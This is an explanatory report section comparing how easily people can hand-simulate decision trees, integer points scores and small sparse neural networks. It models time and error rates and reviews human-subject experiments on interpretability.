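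A person can guess whether a single weighted sum is positive by looking at the signs and the largest products, because each input pushes the total up or down by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. If the total is clearly negative, a ReLU outputs zero, so the person can give the correct output without calculating the sum.

The guess is least reliable when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. On Slack and colleagues' worksheet, one total in the second layer is −0.83. Overestimating it by 1 would make the unit active, and an error of 1 is small when one of the inputs to that layer is 206.54. People's estimates may also be biased. The review *Spatial attention in mental arithmetic* reports that people tend to overestimate the results of addition and underestimate those of subtraction, most consistently when they choose from a set of possible answers.

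Combining units is harder still, because the effect of an input may reverse. Take a small network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

- The first unit computes x₁ − x₂.
- The second unit computes x₂ − x₁.
- The output is the sum of the two units' outputs.

A network that outputs the absolute difference between its two inputs has four weights in its first layer, all of them 1 or −1, and a person could calculate its output in seconds. But guessing the output by adding the separate effects of the inputs can give the wrong answer. When both inputs are 5, the output is 0, and raising either input to 8 makes it 3. Someone who adds the two effects would expect 6 when both inputs are 8, but the output is 0.

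Remembering examples might help someone who has already seen many of the network's outputs, like the students who studied 16 cases in Hase and Bansal's experiment. A person simulating an unfamiliar network has no examples to remember, so they have to calculate its output or recognise what the units do together.

### Scores that people add by hand

Doctors and nurses have used weighted sums at the bedside for decades. The Apgar score for newborns gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and adds them up. This takes no multiplication or decimals, and the total never exceeds 10. Such scores are strong evidence that a weighted sum can be simulatable in Lipton's sense.

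Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a way to train models of this kind, supersparse linear integer models (SLIM), which they published in 2016. SLIM allows only whole-number weights, for example from −10 to 10, and chooses those that minimise

share of wrong predictions + C₀ × (number of nonzero weights) + ε × (sum of the absolute weights)

C₀ sets how much accuracy a further weight must add to be included. The last term is an L1 penalty, but ε is so small that the term only picks the smallest weights from sets that do equally well. SLIM therefore limits the number of weights directly, whereas an L1 penalty alone limits their total size and leaves weights such as −2.42. SLIM is much harder to optimise, because training has to search among whole numbers instead of adjusting weights gradually.

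One SLIM score screens patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

The model predicts sleep apnoea if the total is above 1. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 gets 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so the prediction is yes. Each feature is either present or absent, so instead of multiplying, a person only decides whether to include its points. Among patients not used in training, the model identified about 61% of those with sleep apnoea and wrongly flagged about 21% of those without it.

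People still make mistakes with such scores. In a 2006 classroom comparison, Prytherch and colleagues had nurses calculate early warning scores, which give points for abnormal vital signs. The nurses made more errors with pen and paper than with a handheld computer that did the scoring. Before adding the points, a nurse has to find the right range for each reading. This requires comparing the reading with thresholds, as in a decision tree, so a tree would not remove this source of error.

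A score like this resembles one unit of a network. In a larger network with yes-or-no inputs and whole-number weights, the first layer would be just as easy to compute, but its units could output numbers such as 4 or 7. The person would then have to multiply those outputs by the second layer's weights and keep track of several totals instead of one. Whole-number weights would still avoid decimals and make many of the products familiar.

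### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that models often don't need precise weights. His simplest alternative was to put all the variables on a common scale, decide whether each should count for or against the outcome, and add them with equal weights. In one example, human judges and models predicted the grades of 90 graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten measures. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. The model with regression weights reached 0.57 on new cases, and the model with equal weights reached 0.60.

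Equal weights can do this well because variables that predict the same outcome often overlap, and because weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect chance. Regression weights sometimes do better, though. When the task was to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients using a personality test, regression weights had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

Dawes also gave an example that needs almost no arithmetic, in which a couple's score is how often they make love minus how often they argue. Of 30 couples who called their marriage happy, 28 had a positive score, while all 12 unhappy couples had a negative one. Both quantities were already counts over the same period. Someone has to put measures such as age and blood pressure on a common scale before adding them. If the person simulating the model has to do this, a fair test of simulation time would include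 that work.

Dawes's argument applies to models in which each input points fairly consistently towards or away from the outcome. Units inside a network need not behave this way, and later layers use the size of their outputs as well as the sign. If a person replaced unit g's weights of −0.21 and 0.05 with −1 and 1 and dropped the bias, they would get 85 − 17 = 68. They would correctly conclude that the unit is active, but would pass 68 instead of 16.42 to the next layer. Simplifying the weights can produce a new model that is easy to calculate, but someone has to check its output against the original's before treating the two as equivalent.

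## Predicted effort for a small tree and a small sparse network

Suppose a hospital has two models for deciding whether a nurse should call a doctor, and both use the same record of ten patient measurements. One is the earlier tree, with its three questions about heart rate, temperature and age. The other is a network with three hidden units, each with a bias and nonzero weights for only two of the ten measurements, so 24 of the 30 first-layer weights are zero. The nonzero weights below are made up, and the models would disagree about some patients.

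### One patient, two models

For the earlier patient, with a heart rate of 120, a temperature of 37.9 °C and an age of 80, the answers along the tree's path are yes, no and yes, and the output is "call".

To get the network's output, the nurse works out a total for each hidden unit, changes any negative total to zero, and then combines the results:

- Unit A: (0.05 × 120) + (0.8 × 37.9) − 35 = 6 + 30.32 − 35 = 1.32. The output is 1.32.
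- Unit B: (0.04 × 120) + (0.03 × 80) − 6.5 = 4.8 + 2.4 − 6.5 = 0.7. The output is 0.7.
- Unit C: (−0.6 × 37.9) + (0.2 × 80) + 5 = −22.74 + 16 + 5 = −1.74. The output is 0.
- Final total: (1.5 × 1.32) + (1.1 × 0.7) + (0.9 × 0) − 1.2 = 1.98 + 0.77 + 0 − 1.2 = 1.55. This is above zero, so the answer is "call".

| | Multiplications | Additions | Comparisons | Operation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, this patient | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
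| Each hidden unit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Final total | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Whole network | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 |

This count treats subtractions as additions and includes the multiplication by zero, although nobody would need to work it out. Other ways of counting give different ratios. Slack and colleagues counted the operations of a computer program, including each memory access and each check for whether the program had reached an end point. They got 17 operations for a path of five questions and 32 for a path of ten. By the same pattern, a path of three questions would take 11.

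### Values to remember without paper

A nurse following the tree has to remember only which question they are on.

For the network, the memory load depends on the order in which the nurse does the calculations. Suppose the nurse works layer by layer and can see the formulas and the record but has nothing to write on. On reaching unit C, they are already holding 1.32 and 0.7 in memory. They work out −22.74, keep it as a running total, and then work out 16. They are now holding four numbers, which is within Cowan's limit of three to five chunks but leaves little room for carrying digits.

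The nurse needs to hold at most three numbers at once if they add each unit's weighted output to a running total as soon as they finish the unit. After unit A, they multiply 1.32 by 1.5 and keep only 1.98. After unit B, the running total is 2.75. During unit C, they hold 2.75, −22.74 and 16.

*The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* (Papp, Sobczyk and Yzelman, 2025) analyses the same saving for computers with a small fast memory and a large slow one. An operation with d inputs needs d + 1 places in fast memory if all the inputs must be there at once. If the computer can add the inputs one at a time, two places are enough for any calculation, but it may have to move values to and from slow memory more often. For a person, paper could serve as the slow memory. The theory leaves out forgetting values or mixing them up, so it gives only the minimum number of values a person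 would need to hold in mind at once.

If the nurse adds each unit straight away, they also have to remember its output for less time. A nurse working layer by layer performs ten operations between finishing unit A and using its output. Crichton and colleagues describe a model by Hitch in which the chance of forgetting an intermediate result rises exponentially with the number of calculations done since. They also cite a study in which students multiplying out expressions such as −3(−4 − 5x) − 2(−3x − 4) made most of their errors on the second bracket, when they had to remember the result of the first. The nurse is in a similar position when working out unit C.

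In a deeper network, holding fewer values in memory can mean repeating work. Suppose a second hidden layer has three units, P, Q and R, and each uses the outputs of A, B and C. A nurse who finishes P and adds it to the final total still needs those three outputs for Q and R. They can either remember the outputs or work them out again for each unit.

| Method with two hidden layers | Most values held at once | Operations |
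|---|---|---|
| Finish each layer and remember its outputs | 6 | 43 |
| Keep running totals for P, Q and R, and add A, B and C to all three as they are finished | 5 | 43 |
| Finish P, Q and R one at a time, recalculating A, B and C for each | 4 | 73 |

Papp and colleagues use the method with several running totals to multiply a matrix by a vector. It avoids repeated work but needs one total for each unit in the layer, so a layer of 100 units would require 100 totals. The method with the fewest values may not be the easiest for people either, since Crichton and colleagues' participants looked back more often when they worked backwards from the answer.

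### Simulation time as a sum of steps

A simple prediction of simulation time multiplies the number of steps of each kind by the time one such step takes, and adds the results:

simulation time = (reads × time per read) + (comparisons × time per comparison) + (additions × time per addition) + (multiplications × time per multiplication)

Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, tested a formula of this kind. They trained seven adults to choose between job candidates by following six rules exactly. One rule was to multiply each candidate's ratings by importance weights and add the products. Another was to go through the attributes one at a time and discard candidates whose ratings fell below a cutoff.

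The formula accounted for 84% of the variation in decision times, compared with 75% when every kind of step had the same weight. Giving each rule its own step times did not significantly improve the fit, which supports using one set of times for trees and networks. Giving each person their own step times raised the figure to 90%, so a fair test should use the same people for both models.

Bettman and colleagues' estimates give these predictions for the patient above:

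| Step | Seconds per step | Steps in tree | Steps in network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a number | 1.19 | 6 | 19 |
| Multiply | 2.23 | 0 | 9 |
| Add | 0.84 | 0 | 9 |
| Compare | 0.09 | 3 | 4 |
| **Predicted total** | | **7.4 seconds** | **50.6 seconds** |

The nurse reads a measurement and a threshold for each question in the tree, and six measurements, nine weights and four biases for the network.

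The comparison time is unreliable because Bettman and colleagues' participants usually made comparisons to eliminate something. Eliminating took another 1.80 seconds, and the two times are hard to estimate separately. Adding 1.80 seconds to each question raises the tree's time to 12.8 seconds, and the network still takes about four times as long.

Both totals are probably too low. The participants multiplied small whole numbers, which is much easier than working out 0.8 × 37.9, so the network's time is likely the larger underestimate. The software also blocked wrong moves, so someone using a printed model would need extra time to find the next step.

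### Accuracy as a product of success rates

If a slip at one step doesn't affect the chance of a slip at another, the chance of getting every step right is the product of the success rates:

chance of no slips = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) uses the same reasoning for chains of spreadsheet cells, and recommends adjusting the error rate to the complexity of each cell. For the two models, assume that people get 99% of the tree's comparisons right and 98% of the network's operations. The chance of no slips is then:

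- 0.99³ = 97% for a path of three questions
- 0.99²⁵ = 78% for a path of 25 questions
- 0.98²² = 64% for the network

These rates are assumptions, but they are plausible. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the usual error rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions such as calculating or writing. The predictions change a great deal within that range:

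| Error rate at every step | 3 questions | 25 questions | Network, 22 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 78% | 80% |
| 2% | 94% | 60% | 64% |
| 5% | 86% | 28% | 32% |

When the error rates are equal, only the number of steps matters, and a path of 25 questions is slightly less accurate than the network. The prediction that a long path is more accurate than the network therefore depends on comparisons being easier than arithmetic.

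Bettman and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. The cutoff rule accounted for 32.2% of the trials with errors and the weighted-sum rule for 27.1%, although people used the two rules equally often. The cutoff rule was much faster (17.2 seconds against 41.6 for three candidates with three attributes) but no more accurate. People using it had to keep track of the candidates and attributes they had already eliminated. Someone following a tree doesn't, so the result may reflect this bookkeeping more than the comparisons.

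Time pressure should widen the gap between the tree and the network. Panko reproduces estimates by Swain and Guttman that moderately high stress doubles experienced people's error rates on step-by-step tasks and quadruples novices' rates. Doubling the assumed error rates lowers the chance of making no slips from 97% to 94% for the tree's three questions, and from 64% to 41% for the network.

The product formula also leaves out differences between people. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that with a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the network's 64% over 22 operations would become 41% over 44. If half the people instead get 99.5% of operations right and the other half 96.5%, the average is still 98%, but 68% of attempts would be free of slips over 22 operations and 51% over 44.

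Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that when failure rates differ from case to case, average success falls more slowly with length than a single constant rate implies. Zhao cites Hamilton's analysis of human success on tasks used to test AI agents, where the fitted curve is so shallow that doubling a task's length would lower success from 64% to only about 56%. A shallow curve doesn't prove that people become more reliable as they go along, because differences between tasks can also produce it. Zhao's remedy is repeated attempts. In a test of simulation, each person could work through several inputs to the same model.

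### Slips that don't change the answer

A person can make a mistake at one step and still reach the right output. If the nurse wrongly answers yes to the tree's question about temperature, they stop early, but the output is still "call". A wrong answer to either of the other questions changes the output to "no call".

In the network, the effect of a mistake depends on its size and where it occurs. The final total is 1.55, so small mistakes in the decimals don't change the answer. Unit C outputs zero for any total that isn't positive, so a mistake there has no effect unless it raises the total by more than 1.74. The nurse could leave out unit B and get 0.78, which still means "call". But if they misplace a decimal point and get 3.032 for 0.8 × 37.9, unit A outputs zero and the answer changes to "no call".

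Mistakes are even less likely to change the answer on Slack and colleagues' worksheet, where all three units in the second layer output zero. The unit whose total is closest to zero has a weight of zero in the last step, so activating it by mistake has no effect. One of the other two totals would have to rise from −221.19 to about 2.4, or from −85.06 to about 8.4, to change the answer on its own.

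Guessing also hides slips. If every attempt with a slip ended in a coin toss between "call" and "no call", people would give the right answer 82% of the time for the network and 98.5% for the tree. A gap of 33 percentage points in correct working would shrink to about 16 points in correct answers. A researcher would also have to check the intermediate results to find out whether people stepped through the calculations.

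### A larger sparse network

The small network has only nine nonzero weights. Wu and colleagues used a much larger one for their two-input parabola task, with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units. Leaving out the biases, it has

(2 × 100) + (100 × 100) + (100 × 10) + (10 × 1) = 11,210 weights.

If 99% of the network's weights were zero, about 112 multiplications would remain. At 2.23 seconds each, these would take more than four minutes, and at a success rate of 98% a person would get them all right about 10% of the time. These figures exclude the additions, biases and activation functions. The network would have only nine nonzero weights, like the small example, if 99.92% of its weights were zero.

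The task itself needs less arithmetic. The rule behind the data is to answer "yes" if y is above 5(x − 0.5)² + 0.4. A person who knew this rule could apply it in five operations (subtract, square, multiply, add and compare). In Wu and colleagues' graph, tree regularisation's advantage over the L1 penalty appeared where the proxy trees' average path length was below five.

### When the order narrows or reverses

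A long enough path cancels the tree's advantage. With Bettman and colleagues' step times, a tree takes as long as the small network at about 20 questions, or about 12 if each question includes the extra 1.80 seconds. With the assumed success rates, the tree is more accurate up to about 44 questions. Between the length where the times match and 44 questions, the tree would be slower but more reliable, so the better model would depend on whether the researcher measured time or errors.

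A network with one unit, whole-number weights and yes-or-no inputs could take as little effort as a short tree, since a person would use it like the sleep apnoea score. In Bettman and colleagues' experiment, people choosing between two candidates with three attributes took 24.6 seconds with weighted sums, 15.7 seconds with cutoffs and 11.5 seconds when they only added the ratings. With three candidates, adding took 18.3 seconds and cutoffs took 17.2. Most of the extra time for weighted sums disappeared when people didn't have to multiply.

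A calculator should narrow the gap but not close it. If the nurse types each unit's formula as a single expression, they perform four calculations instead of 22 operations, but they still have to enter 22 numbers. Assuming they enter each number correctly 99.5% of the time, they would get all 22 right 90% of the time, compared with 97% for the three questions.

A slanted boundary between "yes" and "no" also favours the weighted sum. For the earlier rule that x₁ + x₂ must be above 1, each question added to the four-question path halves the tree's 3% error, so reducing it to 0.1% takes a path of nine questions. The full tree would then contain 511 questions, while the weighted sum still takes one addition and one comparison.

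Oblique trees, whose questions can contain weighted sums, avoid the staircase. *HHCART* (2015) says that they are generally smaller and more accurate than trees with one feature per question, but *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* says that they can contain more information overall because each test is more complex. An oblique tree with one question is a weighted sum with a threshold, so it is no easier to simulate than that sum.

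The network could be easier for people to step through if its units had familiar meanings. Gao and colleagues found that the circuits in their sparse language models often contained units corresponding to natural concepts. If unit A meant "fast pulse with a raised temperature", a nurse could often see whether it was active and would remember that meaning more easily than the number 1.32. The nurse would still need the number to calculate the final total. The meaning might also be unstable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that the same weight can contribute differently to different circuits.

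### Testable predictions

These predictions are for people who have not seen the models before and who have the written-out steps in front of them.

1. Without paper or a calculator, people will take at least four times as long to simulate the 22-operation network as to follow a path of three questions.
2. Writing down intermediate results will improve accuracy on the network much more than on the tree.
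3. Times on the tree will rise with the path length of the input. Times on the network will vary less between inputs, except when people can see at a glance that a unit's total is negative.
4. People who work layer by layer without paper will make more errors on the last hidden unit than on the first, even if the arithmetic is equally hard. Many wrong final totals will match a calculation that uses one unit's output in place of another's.
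5. Adding each unit to the final total straight away will reduce errors in a network with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, people who recalculate units to avoid remembering them will take longer than people who keep several running totals.
6. People will give the right answer more often than they get every intermediate result right, and the difference will be larger for the network.
7. People will calculate a unit less accurately as part of the network than on its own. Zhao found a comparable effect in two AI models, which did worse on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long.
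8. Time pressure will lower accuracy more on the network than on a short tree.
9. As paths get longer, trees will lose their advantage over the small network in time before they lose it in accuracy.
10. A single unit with whole-number weights will take about as long as a tree that uses the same few yes-or-no features.
11. For a slanted boundary such as x₁ + x₂ = 1, people will be faster and more accurate with the weighted sum than with a path of nine questions.

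## Experiments in which people executed trees, rules and networks

The most direct evidence on these predictions comes from Slack and colleagues, who asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. Other experiments compared a few models or varied one kind of model at a time. They support the prediction that arithmetic is slower than branching, but in some of them people made far more mistakes than expected from the earlier calculations.

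### A tree, a logistic regression and a network

Slack and colleagues recruited participants through the survey site Prolific and paid them $3.50 each. Everyone saw one model of each kind, in random order. For each model, they worked out the output for one input and then said what the output would be after a small change to that input. Every answer was yes or no. The researchers chose the inputs so that half the correct answers were "yes" and half the changes reversed the answer. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time on both tasks. They analysed the answers of 930 people who said they had made a full effort and who passed a simple addition question.

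People saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with a box for each product and total. The network's worksheet had a page for each layer. People could use a calculator, and the worksheet included a suggestion to type the final formula into Google's search bar. The data were made up and the features had letters for names, so nobody could use outside knowledge to guess an answer.

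| Correct answers out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

On the original input, people did significantly better with the tree than with the logistic regression or the network. Their performance with those two did not differ significantly. People did better than chance with all three models, which Slack and colleagues took as strong support for the view that all three are simulatable.

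Beating chance is a weak test because a group can do it even when most of its members guess. If everyone who failed to complete the calculation had guessed, only 54% of people would have simulated the tree correctly, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. The gap between tree and network would then be 35 percentage points in correct simulation, compared with 17 in correct answers. The 35-point gap is close to the 33 points predicted for the three-question tree and the 22-operation network, but the match may be luck because the models were different.

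The scores were much lower than predicted. With guesses included, the earlier calculation gave 98.5% correct answers for the tree and 82% for the network. The trees were not always small, since the researchers set no limit on depth and their example has paths of five and ten questions. But even on a path of ten questions, a 99% success rate per question would give about 95% correct answers. People may have found these comparisons unusually hard, because many of the numbers were negative and it is easy to think that −80 is greater than −64. Some may also not have tried as hard as they said.

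The prediction for the network depends on its size, which is unclear. The paper's text describes one hidden layer with three units, but its printed worksheet appears to have two such layers. The table below counts operations in the same way as for the 22-operation network and assumes that people get 98% of operations right and guess after a mistake.

| Hidden layers | Operations, two to five inputs | Predicted correct answers |
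|---|---|---|
| One | 22–40 | 82–72% |
| Two | 43–61 | 71–65% |

The actual figure of 60% is below both ranges, even though participants had boxes for intermediate results and could use a calculator. Either the assumed success rate was too high for these participants or, as Slack and colleagues suspected, some of them did not understand the tasks with arithmetic.

### An unnecessary last step

People were right only four percentage points more often with logistic regression than with the network. This is surprising because the calculation for logistic regression is much shorter, with at most five products and one total.

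One possible reason is that both worksheets ended with the same awkward formula, in which people had to calculate

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. They didn't need this formula to get the answer. The result is at least 0.5 whenever the total is zero or more, so a person who knew this could simply look at the sign of the total. The worksheet gave no such shortcut. Someone who added up five products correctly could still lose the answer by mistyping a minus sign or a bracket in the exponent.

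The tree required no comparable formula, so some of its lead may come from how the researchers presented the other models. Replacing the formula with "answer yes if the total is zero or more" would leave every answer unchanged and make the comparison fairer. The change would probably help most with the logistic regression, where the formula was a larger share of the work.

The data should also have suited the logistic regression, because the researchers rotated three of the four datasets, which would normally produce slanted boundaries. The earlier prediction was that people would do better on such a boundary with a weighted sum than with a long tree path. They did worse with the weighted sum in this experiment, but the prediction was for x₁ + x₂, which needs no multiplication, while the printed logistic regression has weights such as −0.26 and −0.09. The published scores also combine all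 four datasets, so they don't show how people did on the slanted boundaries alone.

### Shortcuts for a changed input

Participants spent much less time on the changed input than on the original. They could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for entering new ones. Slack and colleagues concluded that participants were not rerunning the whole model.

With logistic regression, a person can update the old total when an input changes instead of repeating the whole calculation. If an input with a weight of −0.26 rises by 4, they subtract 1.04 from the total. With a tree, they can check whether the changed feature appears on the path they followed and, if so, whether the new value is still on the same side of the threshold.

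The network has no shortcut that works in every case, because a change to one input can turn several units on or off. In the printed example, *a* changes from −85 to −89. All three units in the second layer still output zero, so the answer remains "No", but a person has to trace the change through two layers to be sure. When an input to the network was changed, 54% of people gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than chance. Many people may have worked through the network once and still had little idea how it would respond to a nearby input.

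### Operation count as a measure of effort

Slack and colleagues proposed the operation count as a common scale for different kinds of model. They rewrote each model's prediction code in plain Python and used a tracing tool to record every low-level instruction while the code ran. The tool counted arithmetic and true-or-false operations separately. About two thirds of the operations on a tree's path were true-or-false.

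The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, that people would take longer and that they would make more mistakes as the operation count rose. The results clearly supported the hypothesis about time. Accuracy fell with the operation count for trees but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or for networks.

The design made such a trend much easier to find for trees. A tree's operation count varies with the path an input takes, while every input to a given logistic regression model or network had the same count. The datasets had two, two, three and five features, so logistic regression and the networks probably each had only about three different counts. Slack and colleagues also point out that these counts covered a smaller range than those for trees.

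Accuracy on the networks had little room to fall, since the average was only ten percentage points above guessing. Dividing 930 people among eight inputs for each of four datasets also left only about 29 people per input. With so few, chance alone would typically move the accuracy for one input by about nine points. That noise could easily hide a modest decline, especially if some people had misunderstood the worksheet.

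People consistently failed on the largest networks. The researchers suggest people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but they didn't test trees or logistic regressions of that size, so they couldn't tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the failures.

An unweighted count treats looking up a threshold and multiplying −85 by −2.42 as one operation each, but nobody would expect them to take a person the same time. Bettman and colleagues' formula fitted decision times better when each kind of step had its own weight. The unweighted count is useful for comparing two paths through a tree, where the steps are alike, but much less useful for comparing a tree with a network.

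### Thirty minutes on one network

Some people took more than 30 minutes to simulate a network. The calculations on the printed worksheet should take under two minutes, based on Bettman and colleagues' step times. Those step times are probably too short for decimals, but that can't easily explain such a large difference.

Slack and colleagues interpreted the long times as effort. They suggest that people in ordinary life would have given up, while the participants may have continued because they feared losing their payment. But an online timer keeps running when someone takes a break. Another online study, described below, excluded anyone who took over five minutes on a single question, on the assumption that they had been distracted. Applying that rule to the network worksheets might remove people who were slowly working through every box.

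The slowest times are therefore weak evidence of how long the calculation takes. The increase in time across the whole range of operation counts is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a few extreme cases. It also agrees with the prediction that a network takes much longer than a short path, although the paper's text doesn't give the average times needed to calculate a ratio.

### A network with binary weights

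In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) timed people working through a network that required much easier arithmetic. They had trained models to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart. Fifteen people worked out which action a decision tree, a decision list (which has the same structure as a fast-and-frugal tree) and a simplified network would each choose in five situations.

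The researchers had meant to use a real network from their experiments, but they found its written-out form too complicated, even though it had no hidden layer or activation functions. So they gave people a version with binary weights, which removes the need to multiply by decimals.

People still took significantly longer with the simplified network than with the tree or the list, and the order of the times was very consistent across people. The researchers used Friedman's test, which ranks the three models by time for each person. With 15 people, the test statistic would be 30 if everyone had the same ranking, and it was 26. This consistency makes the small sample less of a concern.

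The simplified network has binary weights, and a person can skip any input whose weight is zero, as in a sparse network trained with an L1 penalty. But the nonzero weights that an L1 penalty leaves are usually decimals, and a network with hidden units also requires a person to calculate activation functions and several intermediate results. The simplified network is closer to the sleep apnoea score, in which people add a few whole numbers.

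This makes the result fairly strong evidence against sparse networks of similar size. If people are slower with binary weights and no activation functions than with a small tree, decimal weights and hidden units should make them slower still. But a very sparse network might use fewer inputs than the one in the experiment, so the extra difficulty of each step could matter less.

Despite this result, the prediction that people would take about as long with whole-number weights as with a tree could still hold for a points score. That prediction was for yes-or-no features, whereas the position and speed of a cart and pole can be negative or have decimals. Adding them takes real arithmetic even when every weight is one.

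Silva and colleagues reported times but not the number of correct answers. If participants guessed more often with one model, its time would be too short. They probably had more reason to guess with the network, in which case the true difference would be larger. Participants also rated the tree and the list higher than the network for interpretability and usability. After the questionnaire, the researchers showed them the full network, and they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had been given that network.

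### Which trees slow people down

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) found in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* that path length had a clear effect. Their trees had 3 to 11 end points and sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles. In the simplest task, which is simulation in Lipton's sense, 69 people saw a table of an animal's features beside a tree and had to find the animal's class. Each person answered 30 such questions, with path lengths of one to seven.

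People took 17.8 seconds on average and were right 97.6% of the time. Lengthening the path significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons, all of which kept the number of end points and the number of answers per question the same. It didn't affect accuracy. The researchers attributed the few wrong answers to random slips.

These times support the prediction that people take longer on longer paths through a tree. They are also somewhat longer than the earlier estimate of 7.4 to 12.8 seconds for three questions, as expected, because people had to look up features in a table and find the next question. The error rate is about what the earlier calculation assumed. If the average path had three questions, an accuracy of 97.6% would mean an error rate of about 0.8% per question.

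Several things may explain why people did so much better here than with Slack and colleagues' trees, where 77% gave the right answer. The participants were researchers, university staff and students in computing, many of whom had studied decision trees. They had to answer a practice question correctly before starting, and almost all the features were yes-or-no. They could also have used what they knew about animals. Anyone who reads that an animal has feathers can guess that it is a bird without looking at the tree. Familiar features make the task more realistic, but they also make a correct answer weaker evidence that someone simulated the tree.

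Experience made a modest difference. Experts in data mining took a median of 13 seconds and were right 99% of the time, while students took about two seconds longer and were three times as likely to be wrong. People also improved with practice. In an early version of the survey, beginners learned to rest the mouse pointer on the current question while they looked up the animal's feature, which suggests that keeping one's place takes some effort even in a small tree.

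#### Tree size and average path length

A larger number of end points slowed people down only when the task was not trivial. Someone who reaches an output after one question doesn't need to look at the rest of the tree. Questions with three or four possible answers also took longer than yes-or-no questions when the path was longer or the tree more complicated. Such questions can shorten a tree's paths, so path length alone may make the tree look easier than it is.

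People used a different standard when they rated whole trees. Piltaver and colleagues found that the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of end points and 0.74 with the sum of the path lengths to all the end points. They note that one could weight each path by the share of cases that follow it. This would give the average path length that Wu and colleagues used in tree regularisation.

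So average path length is a sensible measure of how long people need for a typical case, but a poorer measure of how complicated the tree looks to them. This supports Wu and colleagues' choice of average path length over the number of nodes. Slack and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Lage, Ross and others that used people's performance to help select decision trees. The selection favoured fewer nodes on some datasets and shorter average paths on others, so no single measure may work everywhere.

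#### Other tasks with the same trees

Piltaver and colleagues gave 52 of the participants other tasks with similar trees:

| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Find an animal's class | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change for a different class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check a statement about a class | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property of a class | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

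The times are an imperfect measure of difficulty because people had to click once for each question on the path to say which features would have to change, while the other tasks took a single click. Accuracy is clearer evidence that people who can simulate a tree almost perfectly may still struggle to discover something from it.

When people checked statements, a negation had a larger effect than a longer path, more end points or more answers per question. This is further evidence that questions should not all count as equally hard when measuring path length.

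### Decision tables, rules and text

A tree may not be the easiest format for a model that requires no arithmetic. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. A propositional rule joins simple conditions, such as "heart rate above 110 and age above 75". Oblique rules contain weighted sums, as do the questions in oblique trees.

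In the experiment that Piltaver and colleagues describe, business students with no experience of the formats used them to classify cases, check whether a model was consistent with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their times, accuracy and confidence. The students did best with decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry.

Familiarity might explain why beginners find tables easier. They have probably used timetables and price lists, whereas Larkin and Simon warned that diagrams help only people who know how to read them. A table also lists the conditions in the same order for every case. In Vessey and Weber's experiment, however, people working out which conditions called for which action did worst with tables. The students' result should count for more here because their tasks included classifying a case, which is much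 closer to simulation.

The size of the model probably matters too. A table may need many entries for a rule that a tree can express with one short branch and one long one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 1992 experiment in which people preferred trees to tables for games. Trees are not always the best format, even if they are easier to simulate than networks.

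The oblique rules are the part of this experiment closest to a network unit, but a ranking with tables at the top doesn't show how much their weighted sums slowed people down. Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska, which found that people preferred trees without oblique questions. That preference is weaker evidence than a measured time, since people might dislike a short sum that they could still do quickly.

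Trees seem to be easier than text. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* reports an experiment in which people predicted a series of decisions made by a computer agent. They predicted significantly more decisions correctly with a tree than with either of two text versions. This agrees with Scanlan's results for flowcharts, but the experiment compared ways of presenting decisions, not branching with arithmetic.

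### Decision sets and intermediate results

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured what makes decision sets slow to use. A decision set is a list of independent rules, and a person using one has to look for the rule that applies, unlike someone following a tree.

The rules described the preferences of imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from experience. In one version, people recommended food for aliens in different situations, and in the other they recommended medicines for different symptoms. A rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding when it is sunny, wants certain kinds of food. People did three tasks, in which they had to find a suitable recommendation, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

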